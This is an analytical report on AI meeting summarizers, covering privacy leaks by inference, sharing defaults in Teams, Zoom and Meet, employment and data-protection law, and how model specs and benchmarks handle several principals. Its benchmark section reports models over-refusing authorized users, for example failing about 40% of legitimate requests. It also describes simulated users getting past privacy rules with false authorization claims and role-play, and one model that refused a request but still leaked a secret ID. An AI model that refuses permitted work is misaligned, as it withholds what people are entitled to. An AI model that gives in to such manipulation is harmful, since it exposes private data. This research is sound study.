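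Some invented numbers show how much she could infer. Suppose Priya thinks there is a 5% chance that Omar is planning medical leave. Suppose too that he would ask for a removal in 60% of meetings if he were planning it and in 5% if he weren't. After seeing the notice, she should raise her estimate to

(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.39.

The notice raised her estimate that Omar is planning leave from 5% to 39%, even though it didn't mention his health. He would be better protected if every summary left out personal matters and carried the same general notice saying so. The notice would then be equally likely whether or not he was planning leave, so her estimate should stay at 5%.

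Leaving out the notice altogether is risky because other details could reveal the omission. The timestamps might start at minute four, or the transcript might still contain a colleague's reply, such as "I hope it goes well, Omar". Omitting the notice would also mislead Ruth, who might assume the record was complete.

Hints of an off-the-record remark can also remain in the summary. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants a user's private records and had them answer routine messages about travel, meals and scheduling. A second model then read only the message and the reply and guessed what was private about the user. In one example, an assistant never mentioned a user's diabetes but asked a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies.

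The recent models in this test rarely stated a secret outright when given a privacy instruction. None of GPT-6.1-Sol's replies named the private attribute, but the second model could still find it within three guesses in 25% of cases. For Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash, the figure was about 16%. A case counted if any of five replies gave the secret away. The percentages exclude lucky guesses, which were estimated from replies written without the private records.

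A summarizer could do the same to Omar. It might omit his leave but add "Tom to learn Omar's part of the work" as a sensible precaution, which would give Priya most of what she needed to guess the rest. One possible defence is to make the software consider what each reader could infer before it writes anything. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports that this kind of planning cut privacy failures by 53% to 80% in its tests of AI agents, but also made the agents less useful, to a degree that varied by model.

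### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the capture | The remark never enters the system | Someone has to act in time, and the record loses anything else said meanwhile |
| Delete from the transcript | Later searches and summaries can't reveal it | The deletion may destroy evidence |
| Leave out of the summary | People who read only the summary don't see it | The transcript still contains it |
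| Write separate versions | Each reader gets only what they may know | Readers can forward and compare them |
| Ask the speaker | The speaker decides what to share | It takes time, and the software may not know when to ask |

Pausing gives the strongest protection if someone does it in time. Fortune mentions companies that give the host a "kill switch" to stop the recording when a conversation becomes sensitive. But Priya, the host of the launch call, hadn't joined when Omar spoke. Letting anyone pause would fix that, although someone could then use the button to hide a decision. Waiting until everyone has arrived isn't a good substitute. In the ConfAIde meetings, the public fact also came up before the last person joined, so a summarizer that waited would have left out every deadline along with every secret.

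Deletion matters because people may search a transcript long after the meeting. If the employer's chatbot can read it, Priya could ask in May who might be away in June. But someone has to find the right passage to delete, and Li and colleagues' results show that a model can do this poorly. In one setup, a Llama model wrote summaries without seeing the transcript, using only a list of events that an earlier step had marked as public. It leaked 0.5% of secrets but omitted the public fact 47% of the time. GPT-4o in the same setup leaked 12% and omitted 13%. Deletion can also be improper if the company may need the recording in a lawsuit.

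Leaving the remark out of the summary takes less effort and is easier to reverse. But it protects Omar only if Priya can't open the transcript. Some organizations avoid this problem by not keeping verbatim transcripts, according to Fortune. A human check can also expose the remark. In the trial system that Baeuerle and colleagues designed, a person reviews the finished summary for private information. If Priya did that job and the software had failed to remove Omar's remark, she would read it during the review.

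Writing a separate summary for each reader may expose the remarks it should hide. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) includes a prompt for summarizing a meeting for one reader, including what other people said that matters to that reader. Omar's leave matters more to a manager planning a launch than almost anything else on the call. Gupta and colleagues found that AI agents wrongly passed on information more often when it looked relevant to the task. Omar's colleagues already heard about his leave from him, so they gain nothing from versions that mention it, and one of them might forward the email. For most meetings, a single summary that is safe for every recipient seems better.

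Asking the speaker is the best remedy when a secret could affect a decision. Suppose only Omar can do the fix, and Ruth can't judge the new date without knowing about his leave. The software could privately offer him a sentence such as "The new date depends on staffing that the team has not confirmed." Ruth would know to ask about the date, and Omar could decide what to tell her. If he refused this sentence too, the software should still not describe the date as firm. The software has to ask him privately, because a pop-up on a shared screen would reveal the secret.

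The software can't ask about a confidential remark it fails to recognize, and few people would answer 20 questions after every call. A sensible default would be to leave personal matters out of summaries, ask about one only when it could affect a decision, and let the speaker request deletion afterwards.

### When the request is hard to honor

Suppose Priya told Tom to sign off the product without repeating the failed test, and added that this was off the record. She could argue that the summary should leave this out because managers need room to think aloud and the software can't determine whether she had approval for the shortcut. If the tool included such remarks anyway, she could give her next order by phone, which would leave no record at all.

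Tom's argument is stronger. The order gives him a duty, and if the product failed, he would probably be blamed for signing it off. Priya wasn't confiding anything about herself, so it isn't clear why she alone should decide that the order is off the record. If the software records every instruction that assigns work, even when someone asks for it to be off the record, it doesn't have to judge whether the order was improper. Priya could still give the order by phone, but then Tom could ask her to confirm it in writing.

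A remark that reveals danger or misconduct is harder to handle. Suppose someone said in confidence before the call that the product could catch fire and that a colleague had hidden the test results. Keeping this secret could get people hurt. The professional rules for occupational physicians allow them to disclose information without consent in the public interest, and it would be odd for a meeting tool to offer more secrecy than a doctor.

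One can argue that a summarizer should keep even serious secrets. For another part of ConfAIde, Mireshghallah and colleagues asked online workers about 270 stories in which someone could reveal another person's secret, for reasons that included preventing harm. Only nine stories had a majority in favor of revealing it. But the secrets were mostly personal matters such as illness and infidelity, and the workers chose between just two sample replies, so the result is weak evidence about whether to reveal that a product might catch fire. Software can also mistake a joke for a confession, and staff will say less if they expect it to report them.

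Both sides have reason to keep the remark out of the ordinary summary, because the person accused might receive it. In one of the ConfAIde meetings, the secret, one of five, is that a colleague is selling company secrets. The test rightly counts revealing this to the colleague as a failure, but it gives no credit for reporting it to anyone who could investigate. A better policy would preserve the passage and send it to someone the employer has named in advance, other than the manager who ran the meeting. Staff would need to know about this exception beforehand, and it should cover only serious harm or crime.

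Omar's own request raises a different problem, because he has no authority over the summarizer. If it obeyed anyone who spoke, Tom could tell it to forget what Lena said, and a visiting supplier could erase a promise. The employer needs rules about whose instructions count, especially for requests made long after the meeting.

However, people of any rank may want privacy about their health. Making Omar ask the host for permission would tell Priya that he had something to hide from her. The software can treat his request as a reason to leave something out without treating it as a command. Anyone could then keep personal information about themselves out of the summary, but not other people's statements or facts about the work. If Lena asked it to drop the failed test because she feared the blame, the summary could leave out her name and still report the test.

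When the software can't determine whether a remark is personal, it should usually leave the remark out and ask the speaker about it soon afterwards. If the remark belonged in the summary, someone can send Ruth a corrected version the same day, but once Priya knows that Omar is ill, a correction can't undo that.

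## When the summary reaches a manager

Priya may learn about Omar's leave, or Ruth may read Tom's account of March, because of a default setting that nobody on the call chose. Microsoft Teams, Zoom and Google Meet differ in who gets the summary by default and who can change it before others read it.

### Who gets the summary by default

According to Google's *New admin controls for "Take notes for me" sharing settings* (2026), Google Meet shares its notes by default with invited guests who belong to the organization. Administrators can choose a wider or narrower group and can stop hosts from changing it. Google counts everyone on the calendar invitation as invited, whether or not they attended. So Ruth would get an email with a link to the notes if she was on the invitation, as would a colleague in sales whom Priya had invited out of politeness.

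The notes may also start without anyone deciding to take them. Google (2026) announced in July that automatic notes for meetings of three or more people would be on by default for its Business plans and off for its Enterprise plans. The change would not affect users before September 21. Business customers are probably smaller companies, which are less likely to have a lawyer who checks such settings.

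On Teams, anyone in the organization who is on the invitation can open a recap page without waiting for an email. The organizer or a presenter can also send the summary in an email that Teams drafts and addresses to everyone invited. Organizers can restrict the recap to themselves or to named people, but the default in the meeting options is "Everyone".

Microsoft requires a Teams Premium or Copilot license for the AI features. If the company bought licenses for its managers first, Priya and Ruth could read an AI summary of what Lena said, but Lena couldn't.

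Zoom's default audience is much smaller, with only the host having access, according to Northwestern University's *Zoom AI Frequently Asked Questions*. The host can edit the summary and forward it to anyone. Universities set up their own accounts, so an employer's settings may differ. In *Zoom AI companion sharing*, a March 2026 post on Zoom's forum, a customer complained that summaries went only to attendees, although the account was set to send them to everyone invited. If that is typical, Ruth would have to ask Priya for a copy.

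The table shows the main differences. Administrators can change many of these settings.

| | Teams | Zoom | Google Meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The organizer, or eligible participants during the call | The host or a co-host | Anyone in the host's organization, unless host controls are on |
| Who can see it | Licensed users in the organization who were invited | The host | Invited guests in the organization |
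| Who can edit it | Whoever sends the recap email can edit the draft | The host | The organizer, whose Drive folder holds the document |
| Who can delete it | The organizer or a co-organizer | The host | The organizer |

Zoom's default is better for Omar because a stray sentence about his leave would reach one person instead of ten, though unfortunately that person is Priya. She could also replace Tom's account of March with "the team agreed a new date" before forwarding the summary, and Ruth would have no reason to suspect the change. With Google's default, Ruth gets the notes at about the same time as Priya, which protects Tom but also sends everyone anything the software should have left out.

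Participants can sometimes keep their own record. Zoom has a personal note-taking feature, My notes, that transcribes a meeting for one user. But Zoom's *AI Companion Security and Privacy* says the host can end this transcription for one participant or for everyone, so Priya could stop Tom from using it.

### Searching across past meetings

A manager can now look at one employee across many meetings. According to UC Today, the recap app Microsoft planned to release in June 2026 covers the past 30 days and lets users filter by participant. Chris Menard Training's *New Microsoft Teams Meeting Recap Features with Copilot* describes a "speaker summary" that breaks down what each person said, and an "executive report" that rewrites the main points for leadership. Teams can also combine up to eight meetings into one audio recap.

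Before writing Tom's review, Priya could use the filter to find every call he was on and read what he said. She might find that he objected to a date four times in a month. Each objection could have been reasonable, but a list of four makes him look difficult, and she wouldn't see his colleagues' similar objections because she didn't search for them.

Access control, the software rules on who may see which information, does little to prevent this. When someone asks Zoom's assistant about past meetings, it uses only the summaries and transcripts that person already has permission to open. This would stop a stranger in another department from reading about Tom, but it may not stop his manager, who was probably in most of his meetings.

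Deleting the transcript may not remove the information either. Microsoft is previewing a feature called meeting memory, available only to some organizations. It keeps an AI-written record of a meeting's topics and details, which Microsoft's assistants use to answer questions. The assistants can still use this record after someone deletes the transcript, and employees can't open the record to check what it contains about them.

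Microsoft doesn't offer selective deletion, so the organizer can delete the memory only by deleting the whole recap. On the launch call, removing every trace of Omar's leave would also remove the recording, the transcript and the summary with Tom's account, which would set Omar's interests against Tom's. A product that could delete one passage everywhere would avoid this conflict.

### Scores, appraisals and discipline

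Some meeting tools also track speaking time, speed and sentiment, according to *AI Meeting Assistants* (Thomas and Pregasen, 2026). Thomas and Pregasen, who are lawyers at Holland & Knight, warn that employers could turn these measurements into engagement scores and performance ratings. They advise companies to switch such features off unless there is a documented need and staff have been told.

Scores of this kind would rank Lena last for participation because she spoke for five seconds of a 40-minute call, about 0.2% of the time, even though she may have said the most important thing in the meeting. Read AI's notetaker also tracks "ghost mode", when someone is muted with their camera off, and the company treats it as a reliable sign of withdrawal. But Omar might turn off his camera because he feels ill. Read AI acknowledges in its own report that people who seem disengaged may process information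 differently, which is a good argument against using the score in a review.

Written summaries can do similar damage when someone uses them to discipline an employee. In *AI Transcription and Note-Taking Technologies*, Argento and Kelley warn that software that consistently misunderstands people with accents or speech impediments could put them at a disadvantage in appraisals, job interviews and disciplinary decisions. They write for Littler, a law firm that represents employers, so the warning comes from the employers' side. An employee with a disability might also need the employer to turn the tool off, or need it on to follow the meeting.

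### A record can help either side

Employers have good reasons to want these records. Ruth can find out what the team decided without calling everyone back, and it's harder to blame Tom for a task that the summary lists as someone else's. People can also pay more attention when they aren't taking notes. Argento and Kelley argue that a ban would be hard to enforce because staff already use these tools, so employers may do better to provide one they have vetted. A company may also have to keep records for a lawsuit.

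Managers already judge people by what they remember from meetings, as an employer could point out, and Priya's memory of March may be worse than a transcript. But a manager's memory is limited, and a searchable archive lets her decide that Tom is difficult and then look for proof. A summary may also leave out the joke or question that explains why someone said something.

Workers seem to share some of these worries. In Tech.co's *Study*, a report on a survey of employees, 48% named inaccuracy or loss of nuance as a drawback of AI notetakers, and 46% named privacy. Some evidently still find the tools convenient, as 29% had skipped a meeting because they assumed the AI would fill in the gaps.

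Tom is the best example of how a record can protect the weaker party. If a summarizer had been running in March, its summary might show that he called the launch date unrealistic and that Priya overruled him. That would be much better evidence than his account at the launch review, because it would have been written before the launch slipped and anyone needed someone to blame. The summary would also include Priya's reasons, which would protect her if they were good.

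However, Tom might not be able to get that record when he needs it. If Priya organized the March meeting, she could delete the recap. Microsoft (2026) also offers a summary without a saved transcript, which leaves nothing to check the summary against. According to Microsoft, Teams keeps the file for 120 days by default, so a summary from March 10 would be gone by July 8, months too early if Priya writes her reviews in December.

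Lawyers for employers mostly recommend short retention, which protects Omar but doesn't treat Tom and Priya equally. Priya can put her version of March in a performance review, which the company will probably keep for years, while the evidence against it is automatically deleted. A fairer rule would let any participant ask the employer to preserve a summary that concerns a dispute about their work. An employer that uses a summary in an appraisal should also keep the passage it relied on and show it to the employee.

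### Whether recording changes what people say

A summarizer could affect a meeting before it summarizes anything, because people may talk differently when they know it is running. News stories tend to cite Read AI's study of 159,870 meetings as evidence. The study used 60 days of customer data and found that, after adjusting for how many of each group were present, managers spoke only about 3% more than other employees and women spoke about 9% more than men. The company's report also describes senior leaders as dominating meetings, but that claim comes from earlier research rather than these data.

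Read AI suggests that people share speaking time more evenly when they know software is capturing their words. *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the organizational researcher Rebecca Hinds, says Read AI commissioned the study, which makes the company's product look good. Hinds writes in Katie Couric Media's *The Hidden "Taxes" Women Pay at Work* that she worked with the company on the analysis.

A more serious problem is that the study only covered meetings where Read AI was running. It didn't compare them with similar meetings that nobody recorded, so it can't show that the software changed anything. Read AI admits that correlation isn't causation and that companies which buy such tools may already run fairer meetings. The study's gender data are guesses based on first names, and its job levels come from the titles people gave themselves.

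Some press coverage was less cautious. In *When AI is Listening, Women Speak More*, Davis contrasts the 9% figure with other studies in which women spoke 25% less than men. Those studies covered different people in different meetings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the AI.

The explanation also fits awkwardly with Read AI's finding that people in the conference room spoke more than five times as much as remote colleagues in hybrid meetings, even though the software was analyzing both. Read AI says people in a room forget about the AI. That may be true, but if the software's presence explains equal speaking time and forgetting about it explains unequal speaking time, the theory would fit almost any result.

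In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, university researchers Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that privately asked people after a meeting what they thought of it. Before the next meeting, the agent passed on their feedback without names, then asked each recipient to set a goal and recall a time they had failed to meet it. In a lab study with 28 people in seven groups, this made speaking times more balanced and improved meeting quality.

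The agent worked less well at a real company. Ten people at a small consulting firm used it over several weeks, mostly for private reflection because they didn't want to upset the hierarchy in their teams. They also had trouble judging feedback when they didn't know who had sent it. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that an AI tool's effect on who speaks depends a lot on who has power over whom.

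Neither study measured self-censorship. Tom could leave out March when the summarizer is on and still talk for the same ten minutes, so his speaking time wouldn't reveal the omission. Researchers could test for self-censorship by switching a summarizer on for a random half of a team's meetings and asking people privately afterwards what they had decided not to say. It is reasonable to expect some loss of candor when the person who reads the summary also writes the performance reviews, but nobody can say how much without such a test.

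### Consent and monitoring law in the United States

US law focuses on whether people agreed to the recording. The federal Wiretap Act and most state laws require the consent of only one participant, while about a dozen states require everyone's. Argento and Kelley call these laws the greatest risk for employers that use AI notetakers. Under the federal act, a person can recover the greater of $10,000 or $100 for each day of violation. Few courts have ruled on whether a tool that only takes notes intercepts a conversation.

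Even in a one-party state, it is unclear whether anyone consented to the recording of the launch call. The person who consents has to be part of the conversation, but the employer's default setting started the summarizer automatically. The employer could argue that Omar and his colleagues consented by staying on a call that displayed a recording notice, but Omar's request for secrecy suggests that he hadn't seen it.

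An explicit prompt would settle some of this. Google (2026) announced a feature that requires participants to agree before notes, recording or transcription begin, but it is off by default, and Google paused the rollout in June to improve it. Even with a good prompt, Lena could decline and leave the call, but few junior analysts would do that in a meeting their manager is running.

Colorado, Illinois and Texas require employers to get consent before collecting biometric information, which can include a stored voice sample. Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to give written notice before monitoring staff electronically. Tom learns from such a notice that the company may record him, but it doesn't give him a right to refuse or to limit what Priya does with the result.

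The National Labor Relations Act protects some of what people say by giving most private-sector employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions, with or without a union. If Tom said on behalf of the team that the new date would force everyone to work weekends, the act would probably protect him from punishment for it. It probably wouldn't protect a personal complaint that Priya ignored his advice about the launch. The act also excludes supervisors, so it may not cover Priya.

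It is less clear when recording itself violates the act. In a 2022 memo, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, proposed treating some intrusive monitoring as presumptively illegal. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025. Employers still can't spy on workers' organizing, and a summarizer that keeps running after the manager leaves could record a conversation about it.

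### European limits on reuse

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation deals more directly with what happens after the recording. An employer needs a legal basis for collecting personal data, should collect no more than it needs, and can't reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. If the company told staff that summaries were for tracking decisions, Priya would struggle to justify searching them for Tom's review. Health information such as Omar's gets extra protection. Employees can also ask for a copy of their personal data, which might be how Tom gets the March summary.

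European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, so a company usually needs a legal basis other than consent. If it relies on its legitimate interests, for example, it has to weigh them against the employees' rights. Weighing these interests seems more realistic than asking Lena to click "agree".

Some countries also give workers a collective say. In German workplaces where the staff have elected a works council, the Works Constitution Act requires the employer to get the council's agreement before introducing technology to monitor behavior or performance. German courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The council could therefore insist that nobody use summaries in appraisals, a stronger protection than any one employee could negotiate.

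The EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a person's voice or face. The ban would cover a tool that decided Tom was angry from his tone of voice, but not one that reached the same conclusion from the words in the transcript, although data protection law would still apply to that tool. A "negative sentiment" score would hurt Tom equally in both cases, even though the distinction makes sense as a limit on biometric technology.

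### Lawsuits, privilege and evidence

Most of the lawsuits over notetakers concern the vendors. In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation, a proposed class action in California that combines several suits, alleges that Otter recorded private conversations without participants' consent and used the transcripts to train its technology. The case was still pending in May 2026, when Argento and Kelley wrote about it.

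*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a more recent case, a suit against Granola, which takes audio directly from a user's computer, so other people on the call don't see a bot. The plaintiff argues that people can't consent to a notetaker they don't know about. Granola's customers did consent, which would normally satisfy the federal act. The plaintiff replies that one person's consent doesn't count when the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or wrong. This may be difficult to prove, because one of the alleged wrongs is the recording itself, which the plaintiff says violates California's stricter law.

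In July 2026 a court dismissed a complaint against Google over AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that the AI had accessed or explained how it had harmed them. They have since amended the complaint. Omar could meet that requirement more easily, since he could point to the sentence about his leave and to whoever read it. But his grievance would mainly be with his employer, and none of these cases would settle what a manager may do with a summary that the company obtained lawfully.

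Companies have their own reasons to restrict who gets a summary. Attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, can be lost when the advice reaches outsiders. *A senior comms exec says your AI notetaker could be your company's biggest liability* (Angelo, 2026) quotes corporate adviser Arielle Patrick, who says she has often seen clients lose privilege after a notetaker sent out confidential notes, though she names no cases. Argento and Kelley say more cautiously that courts may examine whether sending a conversation to the vendor gives up the privilege. If a lawyer had joined the launch call to advise on the failed test, automatically emailing the summary to everyone invited would be a bad idea in any case.

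Summaries can also become evidence through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents. Thomas and Pregasen point out that the recording, the transcript and the summary can contradict one another. If the product later injured someone, the company might have to explain why a failed test mentioned in the transcript was missing from the summary it sent to a director. Employers therefore have a selfish reason to want Lena's remark in the summary.

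A court may not accept a transcript as accurate, as the lawyers who relied on one from Otter found in April 2026. Tom would be in a stronger position with the audio, or with a colleague who remembered the meeting. A summary alone would be weaker than a transcript, because it is the software's account of what he said.

An employer could follow all of these laws and still treat Tom badly. Even if everyone on the launch call had consented, the company had given the required notices, and nobody had scored anyone's emotions, the summary could still say that "the team reviewed the timeline and agreed a new date". Employment or defamation law might help Tom if a false statement cost him his job, but no consent or monitoring law requires a summary to include his side or Lena's failed test. In most US workplaces, the law also lets the employer decide whether Priya may search old summaries before she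 writes his review. Requirements for a fuller summary and limits on searches have to come from the employer's policy and the instructions it gives the software.

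## Writing rules for an assistant with several principals

The company that trained a summarizer's language model wrote rules about whose instructions the model should follow, and the vendor or the employer adds its own. An employer writing a policy for meeting summaries should therefore start with what that company has settled and what it has left open.

### Whose instructions count

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it to train them. It gives Claude three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators that build products on the model, and the users of those products. Anthropic has the most authority, and operators normally have more than users. Claude isn't supposed to obey any of them unconditionally, because acting ethically generally comes before being helpful.

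An operator can also give users different amounts of authority. It could tell Claude that Priya decides the summary's length and Lena decides how it describes test results, and Claude should generally follow that. If the operator doesn't specify this, Claude has to judge from context how much weight to give each user's instructions.

OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec. In the version that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025, every instruction has one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

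1. Root: rules in the Spec that nobody can override.
2. System: rules that only OpenAI can set.
3. Developer: instructions from the business that builds the product, roughly what Anthropic calls an operator.
4. User: instructions from the person using the product.
5. Guideline: defaults, such as tone, that a user can change without saying so explicitly.

A higher-level instruction overrides a lower-level one, and a later message overrides an earlier one at the same level. Quoted text and the output of other software have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some.

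After smaller updates in December 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI published a larger revision of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version updates the chain of command, but its basic arrangement is familiar. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within those constraints.

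The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The launch review is a difficult case, and the main new criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in such cases.

Both companies ask their models to consider people who give them no instructions. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward these people, but not to represent their interests as it would a principal's. In its 2025 version, OpenAI tells models to consider what third parties would plausibly want when interpreting an instruction, and to prefer actions that disrupt other people as little as possible. One of the five values in the 2026 version is care, which includes paying attention to the circumstances of anyone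 the model's work affects. None of this guidance gives Tom or Lena a right to appear in the summary.

### What the published rules leave open

On the launch call, the operator is the vendor, the employer or both. Priya is a user, and so is Ruth if she asks the software for a summary. Tom, Lena and Omar only speak on the call. Their words reach the model in a transcript, which has no authority over it.

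This is mostly sensible, but it means that Omar's request for secrecy gives the model a reason to omit his medical leave without requiring it to. If the vendor had told the model to list every staffing risk, the model would have to judge whether Omar's request justified an exception.

The rules also don't reliably settle a disagreement between Priya and Ruth. Suppose Priya tells the summarizer to leave out the argument about March, and Ruth then asks, in the same conversation, for everything that bears on the date. Both are users, so under OpenAI's 2025 version the later request wins, and Ruth's being a director doesn't matter. If they had asked in separate conversations, their requests wouldn't conflict, and each would get her own summary.

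"Last message wins" works well when one person changes their mind, which is probably the situation OpenAI was considering, but it works poorly when several people disagree. The vendor or the employer can fix this by writing a developer-level instruction about who decides what.

Misleading wording is harder to deal with. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. Priya couldn't get a softened account of March just by sounding annoyed about it, but she might get one by asking outright. OpenAI requires an explicit instruction to keep the change transparent, but Ruth sees only the result, so the change is transparent only to Priya, who typed the instruction.

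Anthropic's standard is stricter in one way, because under it Claude should not create false impressions through selective framing. "The team agreed a new date" could easily do that. But the standard covers Claude's sincere assertions, and Claude may still write one-sided text when that is openly the task. Whether the standard rules out that sentence therefore depends largely on whether the summary is Claude's report of the meeting or a note Claude drafted for Priya, and the product's design determines that more than the model does.

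OpenAI's 2025 version also bars models from enforcing laws or morality on their own initiative, including by whistleblowing. If Priya told the summarizer to leave Lena's failed test out, it could tell her it objects, but it shouldn't email Ruth behind Priya's back. A tool that did would be hard to trust, since software can misunderstand a meeting. But this rule means an employer that wants Ruth to hear about such things has to set up a reporting route in advance.

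OpenAI notes that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product. Default recipients and editing rights are product settings, so a model that follows the Spec perfectly could still produce a summary that goes to the wrong people.

### How well models follow the rules

Even good rules help little if models don't follow them. Yang and colleagues, who expressed the problem as a weighted sum with hard constraints, also built Muses-Bench, which tests 26 models on three simulated workplace tasks.

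In the first task, the assistant receives conflicting instructions. A chief executive might tell it to halt work on a new model while an engineer asks it to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. One score measures whether the assistant picks the right requests to follow, and another whether it carries them out correctly. In the second task, the assistant guards restricted information, such as a salary database that an HR director may see and an engineer may not. A privacy score measures how well it keeps the information from unauthorized people, and a utility score measures how often authorized people get what they ask for. In the third task, the assistant schedules a meeting for people whose calendars clash.

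The table gives the results for four of the stronger models, out of 100.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

The models carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones, and Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 92.4% to 82.0%. GLM-5.3's accuracy fell by only three points.

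Privacy also tended to weaken over a long conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. In most versions of the task, the simulated users tried to get around the rules by falsely claiming authorization, applying pressure or playing a role. This risk is small for a summarizer that writes one summary and stops, but much larger for a chatbot that answers questions about past meetings, because Priya could keep asking it about Omar in different ways.

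In one conversation, the older Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorized request and later revealed a secret session ID while still saying that direct access to the vault was prohibited. A summarizer could make a similar mistake by declining to discuss Omar's health and then mentioning that he might be away all summer.

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed restricted information, but it also failed to give authorized people what they asked for about 40% of the time. A summarizer that did the same would protect Omar but might not tell Ruth about Lena's failed test. GLM-5.3 scored above 90 on both measures, so this trade-off isn't inevitable.

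In a follow-up, all four models served authorized users better when nobody else was in the conversation. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 39 points. Suspicious requests from some users apparently made the models refuse legitimate requests from others.

None of the three tasks involves writing a summary, and the users are simulated, so the scores don't measure how often a model would make errors in meeting notes. A bigger limitation is that Muses-Bench tests whether models follow the rules they receive, not whether those rules are right. In the first task, the person with more authority wins a conflict, so a summarizer that cut Tom's account because Priya outranks him might count as a success.

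Yang and colleagues call the benchmark's fixed hierarchy a parameter of the test and "not a recommendation", and warn that relying on seniority alone could reinforce existing inequalities of power. They would base authority on an explicit policy about who owns a task, who has delegated it and who has consented, and would let users contest the assistant's decisions.

Models may not always follow such a policy if it contradicts people's job titles. The researchers gave the highest authority to the most junior person in each scenario, often an intern, and told the models that authority came from owning the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, which suggests that it still relied partly on seniority. An employer that put Lena in charge of describing test results would need to check that the model respected her authority.

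### Model judgement or software outside it

A rule in the model's instructions works only if the model applies it correctly. Ordinary software can enforce the rule instead, so that the outcome doesn't depend on the model's judgement. For example, an access list can stop Priya from opening Tom's private notes however persuasively she asks.

Yang and colleagues tried a version of each approach on the conflicting instructions. In the first, they added a register of verified identities and authority levels to the prompt, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. This raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8, and had no clear effect on two other models, so more detailed rules in the prompt are not a dependable fix.

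In the second, before any input reached the model, an external gate removed every request except those from the people with the most authority. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 64.8%. Qwen3-30B's fell from 60.3% to 55.2%, although that drop could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the gate can also remove context the model needs. They present the gate as a diagnostic tool, not something a company could deploy.

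A meeting summarizer with this gate could reasonably ignore Tom's and Lena's commands about the summary's format. But if it also removed what they said on the call, the summary would contain only Priya's side.

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, describe a more complete system of external controls, which they tested on two of the Muses-Bench tasks. It has four parts:

1. A gatekeeper looks up each user's permissions in the declared policy before any model runs.
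2. A mediator works out a plan for each user, including which goals are mandatory and whether to grant or refuse the request.
3. A separate copy of the model writes each user's reply, using only that user's messages and the information the plan allows.
4. A checker scans the replies for restricted text and replaces any reply that contains it with a fixed refusal.

Fan and colleagues report that, across four models, the system preserved privacy under every type of attack, raised the utility score by 0.28 to 0.39 on a 0-to-1 scale, and improved instruction-following accuracy by up to 48.9 percentage points. These large gains suggest that good external controls can avoid the trade-off between secrecy and usefulness. A model can probably be more helpful when it doesn't have to work out who is lying about their permissions.

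Fan and colleagues call the resulting boundaries "unbreakable", but that word would be too strong for a meeting summary. The benchmark labels its restricted information in advance, along with who may see it. Nobody had labelled Omar's remark, so a model or a person would first have to recognize it as private. The checker also looks for particular strings of text. It would catch "medical leave" if that phrase was on its list, but it could miss "Omar has some hospital appointments coming up". If it did find a match, Ruth would get a refusal instead of a summary.

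The system also treats the core goals of the highest-ranking users as mandatory. If Priya ranked highest on the call and her core goal was to keep March out of the summary, the software would try to enforce that. When a rule is bad, enforcing it reliably makes it worse because the model can no longer object.

It therefore makes sense to divide the work between ordinary software and a model. Software can check exactly who may open, edit, delete or search a summary, because that depends on accounts and permissions. A model has to judge whether a remark is personal or whether a failed test is important, because that depends on what people meant. The people on the call need a way to correct those judgements.

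### A specification for the launch review

The employer could put the following rules into the summarizer's instructions and settings. They are short enough for Tom or Lena to read before a meeting.

| Subject | Rule | Mainly applied by |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Include every decision and task, and anything people said that could change a reasonable reader's view of a decision. Attribute claims to the people who made them. | Model |
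| Confidences | Leave out what people say about their own private lives. If it could affect a decision, ask them privately what the summary may say. This rule beats the one on content, but the summary must not describe an uncertain decision as firm. Send evidence of serious danger or crime to the safety officer. | Model |
| Recipients | Send a draft to the participants first. Send it to the other readers named on the invitation at the end of the next working day, or sooner with the label "unchecked". | Software |
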